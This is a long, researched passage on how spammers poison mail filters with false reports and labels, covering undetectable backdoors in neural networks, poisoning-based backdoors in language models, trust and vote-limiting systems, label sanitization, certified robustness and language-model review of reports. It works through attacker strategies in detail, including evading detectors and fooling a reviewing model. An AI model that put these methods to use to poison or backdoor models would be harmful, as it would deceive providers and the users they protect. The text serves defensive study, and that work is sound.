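Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can tell this network from one trained honestly, provided that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of calculations between input and output, and nobody has shown that it applies to a working spam filter.

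*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the theory to some networks with many layers. Its backdoored models are so similar statistically to honestly trained ones that even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not exaggerate or erase differences too much. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that get almost the same output, which others can't feasibly do. The paper also reported a weakness in the cosine network from 2022. That network's backdoor is still hidden, but people without the key can change the network's answers even more effectively than its owner can.

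Backdoors planted through labels are probably easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors made by data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", because researchers already had statistical methods for finding the traces of poisoned examples.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule about which messages set off the backdoor. Those examples must contain enough information to learn the rule, so a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. The same held in experiments on four language models, where both sides succeeded when the rule was simple and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically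 hard.

Defenders may still miss some poisoned models. They need full access to the model and enough correctly labelled examples of messages that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a provider that suspects nothing won't have those examples. Kaneko's proof covers working out the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

### What a signature adds when the trainer is dishonest

A dishonest trainer can sign a backdoored model, and the signature will be valid because the model is exactly the one the trainer meant to deliver. Google claims that signing lets users trust a model, but it assumes that "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

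The signature still stops anyone else from altering the model on its way to the customer, and it connects the model to whoever signed it. If the backdoor is discovered later, the trainer will find it harder to blame someone else, and customers can stop trusting that signer's other models.

A record of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The trainer of the cosine network uses the agreed program and data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Someone who repeated the training with those numbers would get the same backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, which would work if at least one server was honest.

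Customers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. One method from the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers, which cancels the effect of a small secret change. It fails if the trainer can make a change much larger than the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that some backdoors can be weakened or removed without being found, depending on the properties of the correct answers.

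### When the claim holds

False labels are harder to notice than a changed model when an honest provider trains the filter, signs it and checks the signature each time the filter loads. To change the model unnoticed, an intruder would have to steal the signing key or disable the check, while a spammer could still submit false labels with the report button. The spammer would have to keep the reports few enough, or spread them widely enough, that they don't look like a flood. The attack is most likely to succeed if few honest users report the same mail or they disagree about it, and if the provider tests the filter with labels from the same users whose reports train it.

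The claim that false labels are harder to notice than a changed model fails if the provider never checks the stored filter, or if the attacker is the person who trains it. The claim is also weak for a system that updates its scores continuously, unless the provider can trace every change back to real feedback. No one appears to have measured how often mail providers catch either kind of attack, so the claim is based on the traces the attacks leave rather than on detection rates.

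## How providers decide whose reports to count

A provider can't check every report by hand, so it has to limit how much any one reporter can change the filter. The simplest limit is a cap on the number of examples each user contributes. A provider can also give a user's later reports less and less weight. Bursztein suggests both methods to keep a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, but he does not say that Gmail uses either.

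Suppose a provider counts at most ten reports per account each week. If the watch seller files 5,000 reports from one account in a week, the provider ignores 4,990 of them. Giving less weight to each additional report from an account has much the same effect. If the second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 5,000 reports add up to only about 9.1 full reports. But neither rule limits an attacker who files one report from each of 100,000 accounts, because each report is its account's first and counts in full. At Hearn's 2014 price, the accounts would cost about $10,000.

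A cap on reports from each network address blocks more false reports than a cap on each account, because attackers usually run many accounts from each machine. *BotGraph*, the study of fake accounts at Hotmail, found about 50 active accounts a day for every machine. At that ratio, 100,000 accounts need 2,000 machines, and a limit of ten reports per address leaves the attacker with 20,000 reports. The same limit also allows only ten reports from an office of 500 people who share one address. Bursztein warns that such limits encourage attackers to get more accounts and addresses, and he considers the limits a major cause of the black market in both.

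### Asking a random sample

A provider can also choose which users vote. Microsoft's Spam Fighters programme sends members a copy of one of their own messages, at most once a day, and asks whether it is spam. WinCert's *Outlook.com and Office 365 Spam Fighters program* explains that Microsoft invites users at random and that nobody can apply to join. Members also vote on mail that the filter has classified as spam, so they supply some of the not-spam labels that users rarely give on their own.

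Microsoft trains its filter on these votes. Terry Zink, who worked on Microsoft's email service, wrote that the company combined the votes into a training set and updated the filter several times a day, as quoted in Word to the Wise's *Engagement filters for B2B mail* (2017). Microsoft also uses ordinary reports, since its *Fighting Junk Email* lists user feedback as a separate source of training data.

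Random selection makes a large number of accounts much less useful to an attacker. If he has 100,000 accounts at a provider with 500 million, he will receive only about two of every 10,000 invitations. He can accept every invitation while most people ignore theirs, so his share of the votes could be larger. If one honest user in a hundred accepts, he gets about 2% of the votes. He can also influence what Microsoft asks him about, because an account that receives only the watch advertisement can't vote on anything else. Microsoft compares the votes of people who received similar mail, so this tactic would matter most for an advertisement that few other members had received.

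### Weighting reports by the reporter's record

Zheleva and colleagues designed a system that gives more weight to reports from users who have reported spam accurately in the past. It runs alongside a provider's ordinary filter and looks for spam campaigns that the filter has missed. It recognises a campaign by giving each message a signature, a short code that usually stays the same when a spammer makes small changes to the text.

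Every user has a trust score between 0 and 1, and new users start at 0. When people report a message as spam, the system adds up the scores of the trusted reporters, meaning those whose trust is above a minimum called θ_trust:

message score = Σ trust(u), for every trusted user u who reported the message

If the total is above a second threshold, θ_spam, the system treats all mail with that signature as spam. It then rewards one or more of the first people who reported it. A reward raises a user's trust from T to

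T' = T + α(1 − T)

A user can get only one reward in each period, such as a day. If a user reports a message as not spam when the system has already classified it as spam, that user's trust falls to

T' = T − βT

This can happen any number of times. The provider chooses α and β, both between 0 and 1. The researchers recommend a low α and a high β, so that trust is hard to gain and easy to lose.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a new user's trust is 0.10 after one reward, 0.19 after two, 0.27 after three and 0.81 after 16. One wrong not-spam report at that point cuts it to 0.41, and the user needs 11 more rewards to get back above 0.8.

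### The time and accounts an attacker needs

Each reward closes a fraction α of the gap between the user's trust and 1, so after n daily rewards the gap is (1 − α)^n. The shortest time in which a new account can become trusted is therefore

n ≥ log(1 − θ_trust) / log(1 − α) days

An attacker whose accounts have only just become trusted then needs at least this many of them to get a message blocked:

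m ≥ θ_spam / θ_trust accounts

Suppose α is 0.1, θ_trust is 0.8 and θ_spam is 50. The first formula gives log 0.2 / log 0.9, or 15.3, so the attacker must wait 16 days. The second gives 50 / 0.8, or 62.5, so he needs 63 accounts. They would cost only $6.30 at Hearn's price, but each must earn 16 rewards, or 1,008 in total, so most of his effort goes into earning trust. If he continues until day 44, each account's trust reaches 0.99 and he needs only 51 accounts.

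These figures apply to someone who wants to block a rival's newsletter. The watch seller, who wants his own advertisement delivered, can't use this system because not-spam reports never unblock a message and only reduce trust in the accounts that file them. His reports could still mislead the provider's ordinary filter if the provider trains it on them without considering who sent them.

A provider can make attackers wait longer by lowering α, but this also delays honest newcomers. With α at 0.05, both need 32 days. In their main tests on real reports, Zheleva and colleagues used much looser settings, with α and θ_trust both at 0.3, so a single reward brought a new account up to the minimum.

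### Tests with real and simulated reporters

The researchers first ran the system on the same 30 days of a provider's reports they had used to calculate daily report counts. An expert had identified some of the reported campaigns as definite spam, and the researchers measured how many of these the trusted users had reported.

Most users report too rarely for a small group to be much help. Groups of trusted users chosen from a single day's reporters, then allowed to grow, covered between 5% and 14% of the spam signatures. The combined group of 34,803 people, less than 1% of the provider's accounts, covered 43.8%. But a signature counted as covered if even one trusted user reported it, and a provider using that rule would let any single trusted account block a newsletter. Requiring more than one report reduced coverage significantly.

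The trusted users also reported spam faster. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for everyone else, although the researchers had selected them partly for speed.

This test provides little evidence about how the system would handle attacks. It replayed old reports, so nobody was trying to fool the system, and the system penalised very few users. The test also couldn't measure how often the system would block wanted mail, because the data lacked reliable not-spam labels.

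To study attackers, they simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users reported more often than the others and made up half of each day's reporters. Their reports were correct 30% of the time, to earn trust, and were false not-spam reports the other 70%. Honest users were right 80% of the time. With θ_trust at 0.9, the trusted group eventually looked like this:

| α (gain) | β (loss) | Malicious share of the trusted group | Share of honest users who were trusted |
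|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |

With the strictest settings, the system kept out all the attackers but also 22% of the honest users. With the loosest, it kept out almost nobody, since attackers made up 14% of the accounts it let in, close to their share of all accounts.

The simulated attackers made this fairly easy by filing so many false reports while trying to earn trust. When the researchers had them always report correctly, the attackers got into the trusted group even with α at 0.1 and β at 0.9. They still made up less than 20% of it, because they controlled only 15% of the accounts. Zheleva and colleagues concluded that a provider could keep the damage within reasonable limits unless attackers held most of its accounts.

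Attackers who have become trusted can also do harm by not reporting spam. If θ_spam is a fixed share of the trusted group and many members stop reporting, the remaining honest members may be too few to reach it. The system then stops catching new campaigns, though the provider's ordinary filter keeps working.

### Earning trust in order to misuse it

Cloudmark has run a commercial system of this kind since the early 2000s. Prakash and O'Donnell explained in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (2005) that several trusted users had to confirm a report before the system acted on it. Cloudmark says in *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* that it filters mail for about 180 million people. New users start with no trust, and penalties are larger than rewards.

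Cloudmark's trusted users can unblock mail as well as block it, which makes their accounts useful to the watch seller. The company reports that attackers most often try to unblock their own mailings before sending them to everyone. It argues that a spammer would have to report other people's spam correctly for a long time to earn trust, and would quickly lose it by disagreeing with the majority. Cloudmark sells the system and offers no test of this argument.

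The argument is convincing for a spammer with a few accounts, but less so for one with thousands, because a program can do the correct reporting. It could report competitors' spam, or disposable spam that the spammer sends to his own accounts. Zheleva and colleagues foresaw the second method. A spammer knows exactly when he sends a message, so his accounts can report it first. They suggested rewarding a random selection of the early reporters, but in their tests on real data they rewarded the first.

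Their rules also do little to punish false spam reports. Users lose trust only for wrong not-spam reports, so an account that reports everything as spam may never lose any. If such accounts get a rival's newsletter blocked, subscribers who mark it as not spam lose trust instead, because they are contradicting the system. The researchers suggested penalising not-spam reports only for a limited time after the system blocks a message. They also suggested that operators reduce the trust of users who report mail the operators think is legitimate.

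Judging people separately on their not-spam reports would be fairer, but there are too few of these reports. The researchers' sample contained 30,000 a day, or about 900,000 a month. If each user needed 16 correct reports to become trusted, as in the earlier example, at most 56,250 users a month could qualify.

Zheleva and colleagues suggested that a provider could instead rely on the trust users had earned by reporting spam. Cloudmark uses one trust score for both spam and not-spam reports. This solves the shortage, but it also lets an attacker earn trust by reporting other people's spam for a few weeks, then use that trust to report his own as legitimate.

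When trusted users disagree about a message, Cloudmark marks it as contested and leaves the decision to other criteria. It introduced this rule for newsletters that some people want and others don't. An attacker with enough trusted accounts might get an advertisement marked as contested, which would remove Cloudmark's block even if most trusted users had called it spam.

### Finding accounts that share machines

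A group of accounts can look suspicious even if each has a perfect record. For *BotGraph*, researchers from Microsoft and Northwestern University searched two months of Hotmail logs, from June 2007 and January 2008, for accounts that spammers had registered in bulk. The logs covered more than 500 million users.

The researchers began with sign-ups. Even when many people share a network address, they should create new accounts at a fairly steady rate, so the researchers compared the sign-ups from each address with a moving average of earlier ones and flagged sudden rises. This method alone caught 21.2 million accounts.

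The researchers looked at logins to find accounts that spammers had created more slowly. A spammer has far more accounts than machines, and many of the machines are hacked home computers that their owners switch on and off. He has to move his accounts from machine to machine to keep them in use, so over a month many of them log in from several of the same networks, even though those networks are unrelated. The researchers linked two accounts if they shared enough networks. They counted networks instead of individual addresses to avoid linking honest customers of the same internet provider.

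A result about random graphs explains why cluster size separates spammers from ordinary users. If there are n accounts and each pair has a probability p of being linked, the average account has about n × p links. When this number is below 1, the accounts form only small clusters. When it is above 1, a single giant cluster almost certainly forms, containing a substantial share of the accounts. For 10,000 accounts, this happens when p exceeds 1 in 10,000. The spammers' accounts were generally above this threshold, while ordinary users rarely formed clusters of more than 100.

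The researchers then checked how each cluster sent mail, for example whether its messages were all about the same size. Together the two methods found over 26 million fake accounts. The researchers estimated that at most 0.44% of these, or about 115,000 accounts, were mistakes. Nearly all the accounts in a cluster had usernames with the same pattern, so for this estimate they counted the exceptions as possible errors.

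All these accounts existed to send spam, and the study did not cover what they reported. A provider could use the same links to discount false reports, perhaps by counting each cluster as one voter. An account that only votes still has to log in, but the final check on sending habits wouldn't work for it, so the provider would need other evidence, such as the shared voting patterns that Ramachandran and colleagues used.

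Attackers can avoid the login test by keeping each account on machines in a single network. *BotGraph* argues that this would be too wasteful for spammers, because an account is useless whenever its machines are offline. But downtime hinders someone who sends mail all day much more than someone who needs each account only to file a few false reports.

### Limiting votes by real friendships

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes a different approach, which works even if the attacker has an unlimited number of accounts. They designed SumUp for websites where users vote on news stories or videos, and it relies on links between people who know each other. An attacker can freely link his fake accounts to one another, but he can link them to real users only if those users agree.

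SumUp collects votes on behalf of one trusted user, called the vote collector. Each vote must reach the collector through a chain of links between users, and each link can carry only a limited number of votes. If the limit is one, an attacker with links to 50 real people can deliver at most 50 votes, no matter how many accounts he has.

This simple version would also block most honest votes, because they all have to pass through the collector's own few links. SumUp therefore raises the limits near the collector, using imaginary tickets. If the collector has six tickets and two links, it sends three tickets along each. Everyone who receives tickets keeps one and passes the rest outwards. Each link can carry one vote plus one more for every ticket sent along it, so links too far away to receive tickets still carry only one vote. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number until there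 are more than twice as many tickets as collected votes.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the friendship networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network of three million users. On average, the attacker got about one false vote through for each link to a real user. More than 90% of honest votes got through when fewer than 1% of honest users voted.

Some cases were worse than the average. When one of the collector's four links led directly to the attacker, he cast 800 false votes against 400 honest ones. The collector can mark votes as false, which lowers the limits on the links they came through. After one round, the attacker could cast only 97 votes, and after 12 rounds the system had removed 90% of his links to real users.

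The researchers also applied SumUp to old votes from Digg, a site that put popular news stories on its front page. SumUp would have rejected more than half the votes for about 800 popular stories. The researchers examined 30 of these stories by hand and found no obvious sign of an attack on 15. Many of the others had unusually many voters who had registered on the day the story appeared. Rejected votes are therefore a good reason to investigate a story, but weak evidence of cheating.

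The study did not test SumUp on email. A mail provider could perhaps treat two people as linked if they regularly write to each other. That would work well against accounts registered in bulk, which have few real correspondents, but much less well against stolen accounts, whose owners have spent years writing to friends and colleagues. If the watch seller stole 1,000 accounts from people with separate circles of friends, most of his votes would probably count.

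### What honest users lose

All these methods also reduce the influence of some honest people. In the worked example for the trust system, someone who reports one message a month and earns a reward every time needs 16 months to reach a trust of 0.8. Until then, the system ignores that person's reports. SumUp has a similar effect on people with few links. On Digg, users outside the main connected part of the network cast 12% of the votes, and most of them had no followers through whom a vote could travel.

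Users may never learn that a provider is ignoring their reports. In the system of Zheleva and colleagues, users never see their trust scores, so neither an attacker nor an honest user can check whether an account is trusted enough for its reports to count. Senders may not know how reports are weighted either. Microsoft's *Services for Senders and ISPs* offers them data on how many people complained about their mail, but no explanation of whether some complaints count more than others.

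Giving a few people more influence also makes their accounts worth stealing. If θ_spam is 50, then 51 fully trusted users, about 0.15% of the 34,803 in the test on real reports, can block a message. A thief who takes over their accounts doesn't have to wait 16 days or earn 1,008 rewards. He can't see which accounts are trusted, but he could guess that they include old accounts whose owners often report spam. The system would soon reduce an account's trust if he used it to vote for his own advertisement. But if he used it to report a rival's newsletter as spam, the account might stay trusted for as long as he kept it, because the rules of Zheleva and colleagues don't automatically penalize false spam reports.

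## How labels are checked and retrained filters tested

Some false reports will come from accounts the provider trusts, such as stolen ones with long, honest histories. The provider can still check the labels before training on them and test the new filter before releasing it. Suppose the watch seller's accounts have passed every check on the reporters, and his "not spam" labels are waiting in the next training batch.

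### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Programs that look for unusual examples are poor at catching reversed labels. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) explains that the mislabelled examples closely resemble real ones. The watch advertisement is ordinary spam, and only its label is odd. A provider can find odd labels by comparing each message's label with those of similar messages.

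Paudice and colleagues wrote a program that does this and corrects the labels it finds suspicious. For each training example, it finds the k most similar examples and applies this rule:

new label = the neighbours' most common label, if its share of them is at least η; otherwise, the old label

If k is 10 and η is 0.8, a message labelled "not spam" becomes "spam" when at least eight of its ten neighbours are spam. The program can repeat this until no labels change.

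The researchers tested relabelling against their own greedy attack, which reversed 20 of the 100 training labels. Relabelling brought the error back to about its pre-attack level on Spambase and the breast cancer records, and to very slightly above that level on the handwritten digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

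A large k worked better when many labels were false, and a small one when few were. The researchers chose k using 100 correctly labelled examples that the attacker couldn't tamper with, as many as there were in the training set. But a mail provider could get trusted labels for only a tiny fraction of its mail.

### When most of the neighbours are false

Relabelling works only if most of the labels around a false one are correct. The watch seller's advertisements are nearly identical, so each one's nearest neighbours are mostly the seller's other advertisements.

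Suppose the training data contains 400 copies with the correct label, and the program compares each copy with 11 others picked more or less at random from all the copies. With η at 0.5, every copy takes the majority label of its neighbours:

| False "not spam" labels | Copies labelled "spam" before the check | Copies labelled "spam" after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 99% |
| 400 | 50% | 50% |
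| 1,000 | 29% | 6% |

The program repairs nearly all the damage from 100 false labels, but with 1,000 it reverses most of the honest labels, which helps the watch seller. Paudice and colleagues left the study of attackers who coordinate their examples to future work.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks against five detectors that remove suspicious training examples. One detector removes any example that is too far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Six identical messages get past it because each has five others at a distance of zero. The attacker placed false examples close together and chose them to satisfy the other detectors too. Adding false examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam filter's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%.

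The attacker who defeated these detectors could choose the content of his examples as well as their labels, and he knew the clean training data and the test messages. Older attacks, whose designers had not planned for any defence, failed against the same detectors. A check that an expert can defeat can therefore still stop a careless spammer.

Comparing messages also takes time. Bal and colleagues argue that relabelling and smoothing (described below) do not scale well to large datasets. Their defence trains the classifier on deliberately poisoned labels so that it learns to tolerate them.

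### Features that have not learned the false labels

Many programs find similar messages by comparing features that a classifier has learned. If the classifier was trained on the false labels, it may have learned to group the watch advertisement with wanted mail, where a "not spam" label looks normal.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters using CIFAR-10, a collection that includes 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and an attack that plants a hidden trigger by reversing 3% of the labels. In one version, the trigger is a faint pattern that makes the classifier mistake nearly 95% of dogs for cats.

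The researchers scored each label by how many of the photograph's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. With features from the poisoned classifier, the check ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure rose to 97% with features from a public image model that had not been trained on the labels. A mail provider could try this with a language model trained on unlabelled text, but the study tested only images, and the public model was already very good at recognising these categories.

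A higher score for detecting false labels did not always mean a safer classifier. On the dog and cat photographs, a widely used method called Confident Learning scored 96% by the same measure, and a method that compares each photograph with the average of its category scored 95%. The researchers used each method to delete the same number of photographs, then retrained the classifier. The attack still worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the other method. A high score may not stop the attack because it covers the whole ranking, while a provider deletes only the labels at the top.

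Dey and Islam then let the attacker see the check and choose labels that would pass it. The comparison with category averages, the best method until then, found only 1.4% of these false labels, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. Choosing labels to avoid detection also made the attack much less effective. It now worked only about 14% to 24% of the time after the provider deleted suspicious examples, and four or five percentage points more often if the provider deleted nothing.

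*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned pairs of images and captions and reports good results across 19 attack set-ups. It lists attackers who adapt to the filter and false alarms on clean data as remaining problems.

### Measuring the effect of each message

A provider can also ignore what a message looks like and measure what it does to the filter. Nelson and colleagues called their version of this Reject On Negative Impact. To test one message, the program takes these steps:

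1. It picks 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from mail the provider already has.
2. It trains one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. It counts how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. It repeats this five times with different messages and rejects the new message if the average harm is too great.

The researchers tried the check on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary email. Each dictionary email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more wanted messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 extra errors. A cut-off between those numbers caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

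The method would probably miss the watch seller's labels as well as the focused attack, though the researchers did not test false labels. A falsely labelled advertisement mainly affects how the filter classifies other copies, so the test messages must include some copies to detect the harm. If a provider has 20 million messages and 400 are watch advertisements, the five test sets, which total 250 messages, have about a 0.5% chance of containing one. If that copy is also falsely labelled, the harmful message appears to improve the filter.

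Each test involves training ten small filters. For the 1.5 million spam reports a day in Zheleva and colleagues' sample, that would be 15 million training runs, or about half as many if the provider reused the filters trained without the new message. This is feasible for a simple word-counting filter, but retraining the full filter to measure each report's effect is not. If each retraining took one minute, a single day's reports would need almost three years of computing. Paudice and colleagues mention an approach that takes less computing because it estimates an example's influence without retraining.

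Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned messages in and adjusting the filter's cut-offs for "spam" and "unsure". After a dictionary attack, this stopped the filter from sending wanted mail to the spam folder, but it also made the filter mark nearly all spam as "unsure". It would do little against the watch seller, because he changes the score of one advertisement and leaves the scores of other messages about the same.

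### A guarantee from random noise

None of these checks provides a guarantee about the labels it misses. Other researchers have designed classifiers that calculate, for each message, how many training labels an attacker could reverse without changing the message's classification.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, gave spam filters as an example of a system that needs protection against false labels. Their method can be pictured as a vote among filters. The provider makes many copies of its training data, reverses each label in each copy with probability q, trains a filter on each copy, and uses the majority verdict. Because the copies already contain many random errors, a few more from an attacker can change the vote only slightly.

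If p is the share of the filters that vote for the winning verdict, the attacker can't change it by reversing r labels as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × ln(q / (1 − q))]

Suppose 99% of the filters vote "spam". If the noise level q is 0.4, the verdict is guaranteed to hold against up to 19 reversed labels, but if q is 0.3, it is guaranteed against only four. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote, but it also makes the filters less accurate, so fewer of them agree. With q at 0.4, a 90% majority guarantees the verdict against only six reversed labels. A slower calculation roughly doubles these numbers.

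The researchers used a simple linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. This let them bound the effect of the noise directly instead of training thousands of classifiers.

In one test, the classifier learned to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 photographs. Without protection, an attacker could change the answer on more than 99% of the test photographs by reversing at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each photograph. With protection, 81.3% of the test photographs were guaranteed a correct answer despite up to 23 reversals. On CIFAR-10, half of the test photographs were guaranteed a correct answer despite up to 175 reversals, which is 0.35% of the labels.

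### A guarantee from separate training sets

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, got stronger guarantees by dividing the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. Every label belongs to only one part, so reversing it can change at most one model's vote. The guarantee is half the winner's lead, rounded down if necessary:

safe number of reversed labels = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

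If 80 of 100 models call the watch advertisement spam and 20 do not, reversing (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 labels could at worst produce a tie. The verdict is therefore safe against 30 reversed labels if spam wins ties and 29 if it does not. Even if all 100 models agree, the verdict is guaranteed safe against only about 50.

A spammer usually adds new messages with false labels instead of reversing labels on old ones, and the guarantees against added messages are much weaker than those against reversed labels. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The number of changes is the largest at which at least half of the test photographs were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

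| Models | Reversed labels | Accuracy without an attack | Added or removed photographs | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 9 | 70.2% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 5 | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | none | 44.5% |

Every model can safely learn what the photographs look like from the whole collection if an attacker can change only labels, but each has to learn everything from its own small part if he can add photographs. A mail provider might avoid much of this loss by starting from a language model trained on text the spammer can't influence.

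Suppose the watch seller sends 3,000 false reports. If they are spread evenly over the 100 models, each model trains on 30 false labels. The guarantee covers only 30 changed labels in total, so it no longer applies, although the models may still reach the right verdict if they have enough honest labels. With the same 80–20 split, the provider would need 10,000 models to guarantee the verdict against 3,000 changed labels.

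A large provider might have enough mail to train 10,000 models, but they would be slow to learn about new spam. If honest users filed 400 reports on a new advertisement, those reports would reach at most 400 of the models. The other 9,600 or more could recognise it only by its resemblance to other spam.

If the provider divided the mail by a fingerprint of each message's text, exact copies of the advertisement would all go to one model and could corrupt only one vote. The watch seller could still spread the advertisement across several models by changing a few characters in each copy.

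These guarantees are cautious because they assume that a single false label can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many reversed labels each model could withstand. If every model in the 80–20 example changed its vote only after five labels were reversed, the attacker would need to reverse at least 150 labels.

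With this calculation, ten models gave a better guarantee on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 models did. Half of the photographs the ten models classified correctly were safe against 219 reversed labels, compared with 173 for the 1,000 models. A single model trained on all the data still had some guaranteed correct answers after 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total, were reversed. The calculation is exact only for an infinitely wide neural network, and it doesn't cover added messages.

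### Tests before release

A provider can compare a newly trained filter with the old one before using it to sort users' mail. Bursztein recommends several tests but doesn't say which ones Gmail uses.

In a dark launch, the old and retrained filters process the same live mail, but only the old filter's verdicts take effect. Suppose they disagree on one million out of a billion messages, and 100,000 of those are watch advertisements that only the retrained filter accepts. If engineers sorted the disagreements by sender, the watch seller's domain would stand out, but they would still have to decide which filter was right.

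The watch seller can avoid this by keeping his mailing small until the new filter is in use. If he sends only the 1,000 copies that his own accounts need to report, they make up 0.1% of the disagreements. A slow campaign is also harder to detect if the provider compares each filter only with the previous one, so the test should include some much older filters too.

An A/B test gives the new filter to a small share of users. If 1% of users get it and the watch seller mails 100,000 people, about 1,000 copies land in the test group's inboxes. At the 20% reporting rate from the earlier example, the provider receives 200 spam reports from this group. It receives almost none from the other users, because the old filter puts the advertisement in their spam folders. Only about ten of the watch seller's 1,000 accounts would be in the test group, so honest users would easily outvote them. But the test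 works only if the main mailing happens during it, and a long test delays the response to other new spam.

Backtesting runs the new filter on old mail, whose labels have become more reliable as late complaints came in. It can reveal that the filter no longer detects last year's phishing, but not how it will classify advertisements that haven't been sent yet. The old labels may also include false ones from the same attacker.

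### The reference set

In Bursztein's remaining test, a new filter must correctly classify a curated collection of attacks and normal content, called a reference set or golden dataset, before it is released. The watch seller can't change the labels in this set by pressing a button. Bursztein wrote that the process "will ensure" that if an attack has made the filter significantly worse, the provider detects it before users suffer.

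A test set can reveal a retrained filter's mistakes only on mail like the messages it contains. If none of its 10,000 messages advertises counterfeit watches, a filter that has learned to accept a watch seller's brand name may pass with a perfect score. Even if the set contained ten of the seller's advertisements, a provider that required 99.9% accuracy would release a filter that got all ten wrong and everything else right.

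New spam is the hardest case, because someone has to notice it, check it and add it to the set before it can be used. Experts can speed this up by checking a sample of the messages on which the old and new filters disagree. If the watch advertisement made up 1% of the disagreements, a random sample of 100 would include at least one copy 63% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance would be only about 10%. It would be better to check one message from each group of similar ones, so that a small campaign was as likely to be inspected as a large one.

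Old entries need checking too. A domain that sent spam two years ago may now belong to an honest business, and a filter that correctly accepts its mail would fail the test.

### Review by a language model

A language model can judge a new advertisement by reading it, even if nothing like it is in the reference set. It can also read far more reports than experts can. Wen announced in December 2024 that Gmail's model was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam, but he did not give the earlier number, so the share of reports the model reads can't be calculated from his claim. Google does not appear to have published a newer figure.

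Wen also said that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. He attributed the drop to all the security features Gmail had added that year, so the model's contribution is unknown. The figure comes from user reports, and Wen still asked users to mark suspicious mail as spam.

Automated review could help a lot against vote gaming. An advertisement for counterfeit watches has the same text whether ten accounts or 10,000 mark it as wanted. If the provider lets the model overrule those votes, the watch seller gains very little by buying more accounts. This would work only if the model also reviewed not-spam reports, which Wen did not mention.

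Labels on newsletters are harder to check because the text doesn't show whether the recipient signed up. A model therefore can't distinguish an honest complaint from a rival's false one from the message text alone. The provider still needs users to report what they want and has to decide which users to believe.

Automated review also gives attackers a new target. If the watch seller rewrites his advertisement so that the model classifies it as an order confirmation, his false label passes review and enters the training data. Yang and colleagues used much the same method to make antivirus engines produce false labels.

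A model's mistakes may also be more concentrated than people's. A model that mislabels 1% of messages makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 unrelated messages, and these probably do little harm. But it may give 10,000 copies of one advertisement the same label, in which case either all the labels are right or all are wrong.

Using several different models makes this less likely. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, had three models inspect new files before a malware detector trained on them. Each model examined a different aspect of the file, and all three had to agree before the file could enter the training data. The models kept out 95.6% of the malware that the attacker had altered most heavily, but they also rejected 15.5% of the clean data.

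The most lightly altered files did more damage than the heavily altered ones. When the researchers labelled the files as harmless and trained the detector on them without any screening, the lightly altered files lowered the share of malware it caught from 94.7% to 86.0%, although they made up less than 3% of the training data. The heavily altered files lowered it only to 93.1%. One of the three models, which looked at the structure of the files, was good at spotting the light alterations too.

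The reviewing model also needs labelled examples to learn what spam is. If it trains on the same user reports that it later checks, it may learn the watch seller's false labels and then approve more of them. Similarly, the poisoned image classifier in Dey and Islam's experiment was almost useless for finding the false labels in its own training data. Wen did not say who labelled the examples Google used to train its model.
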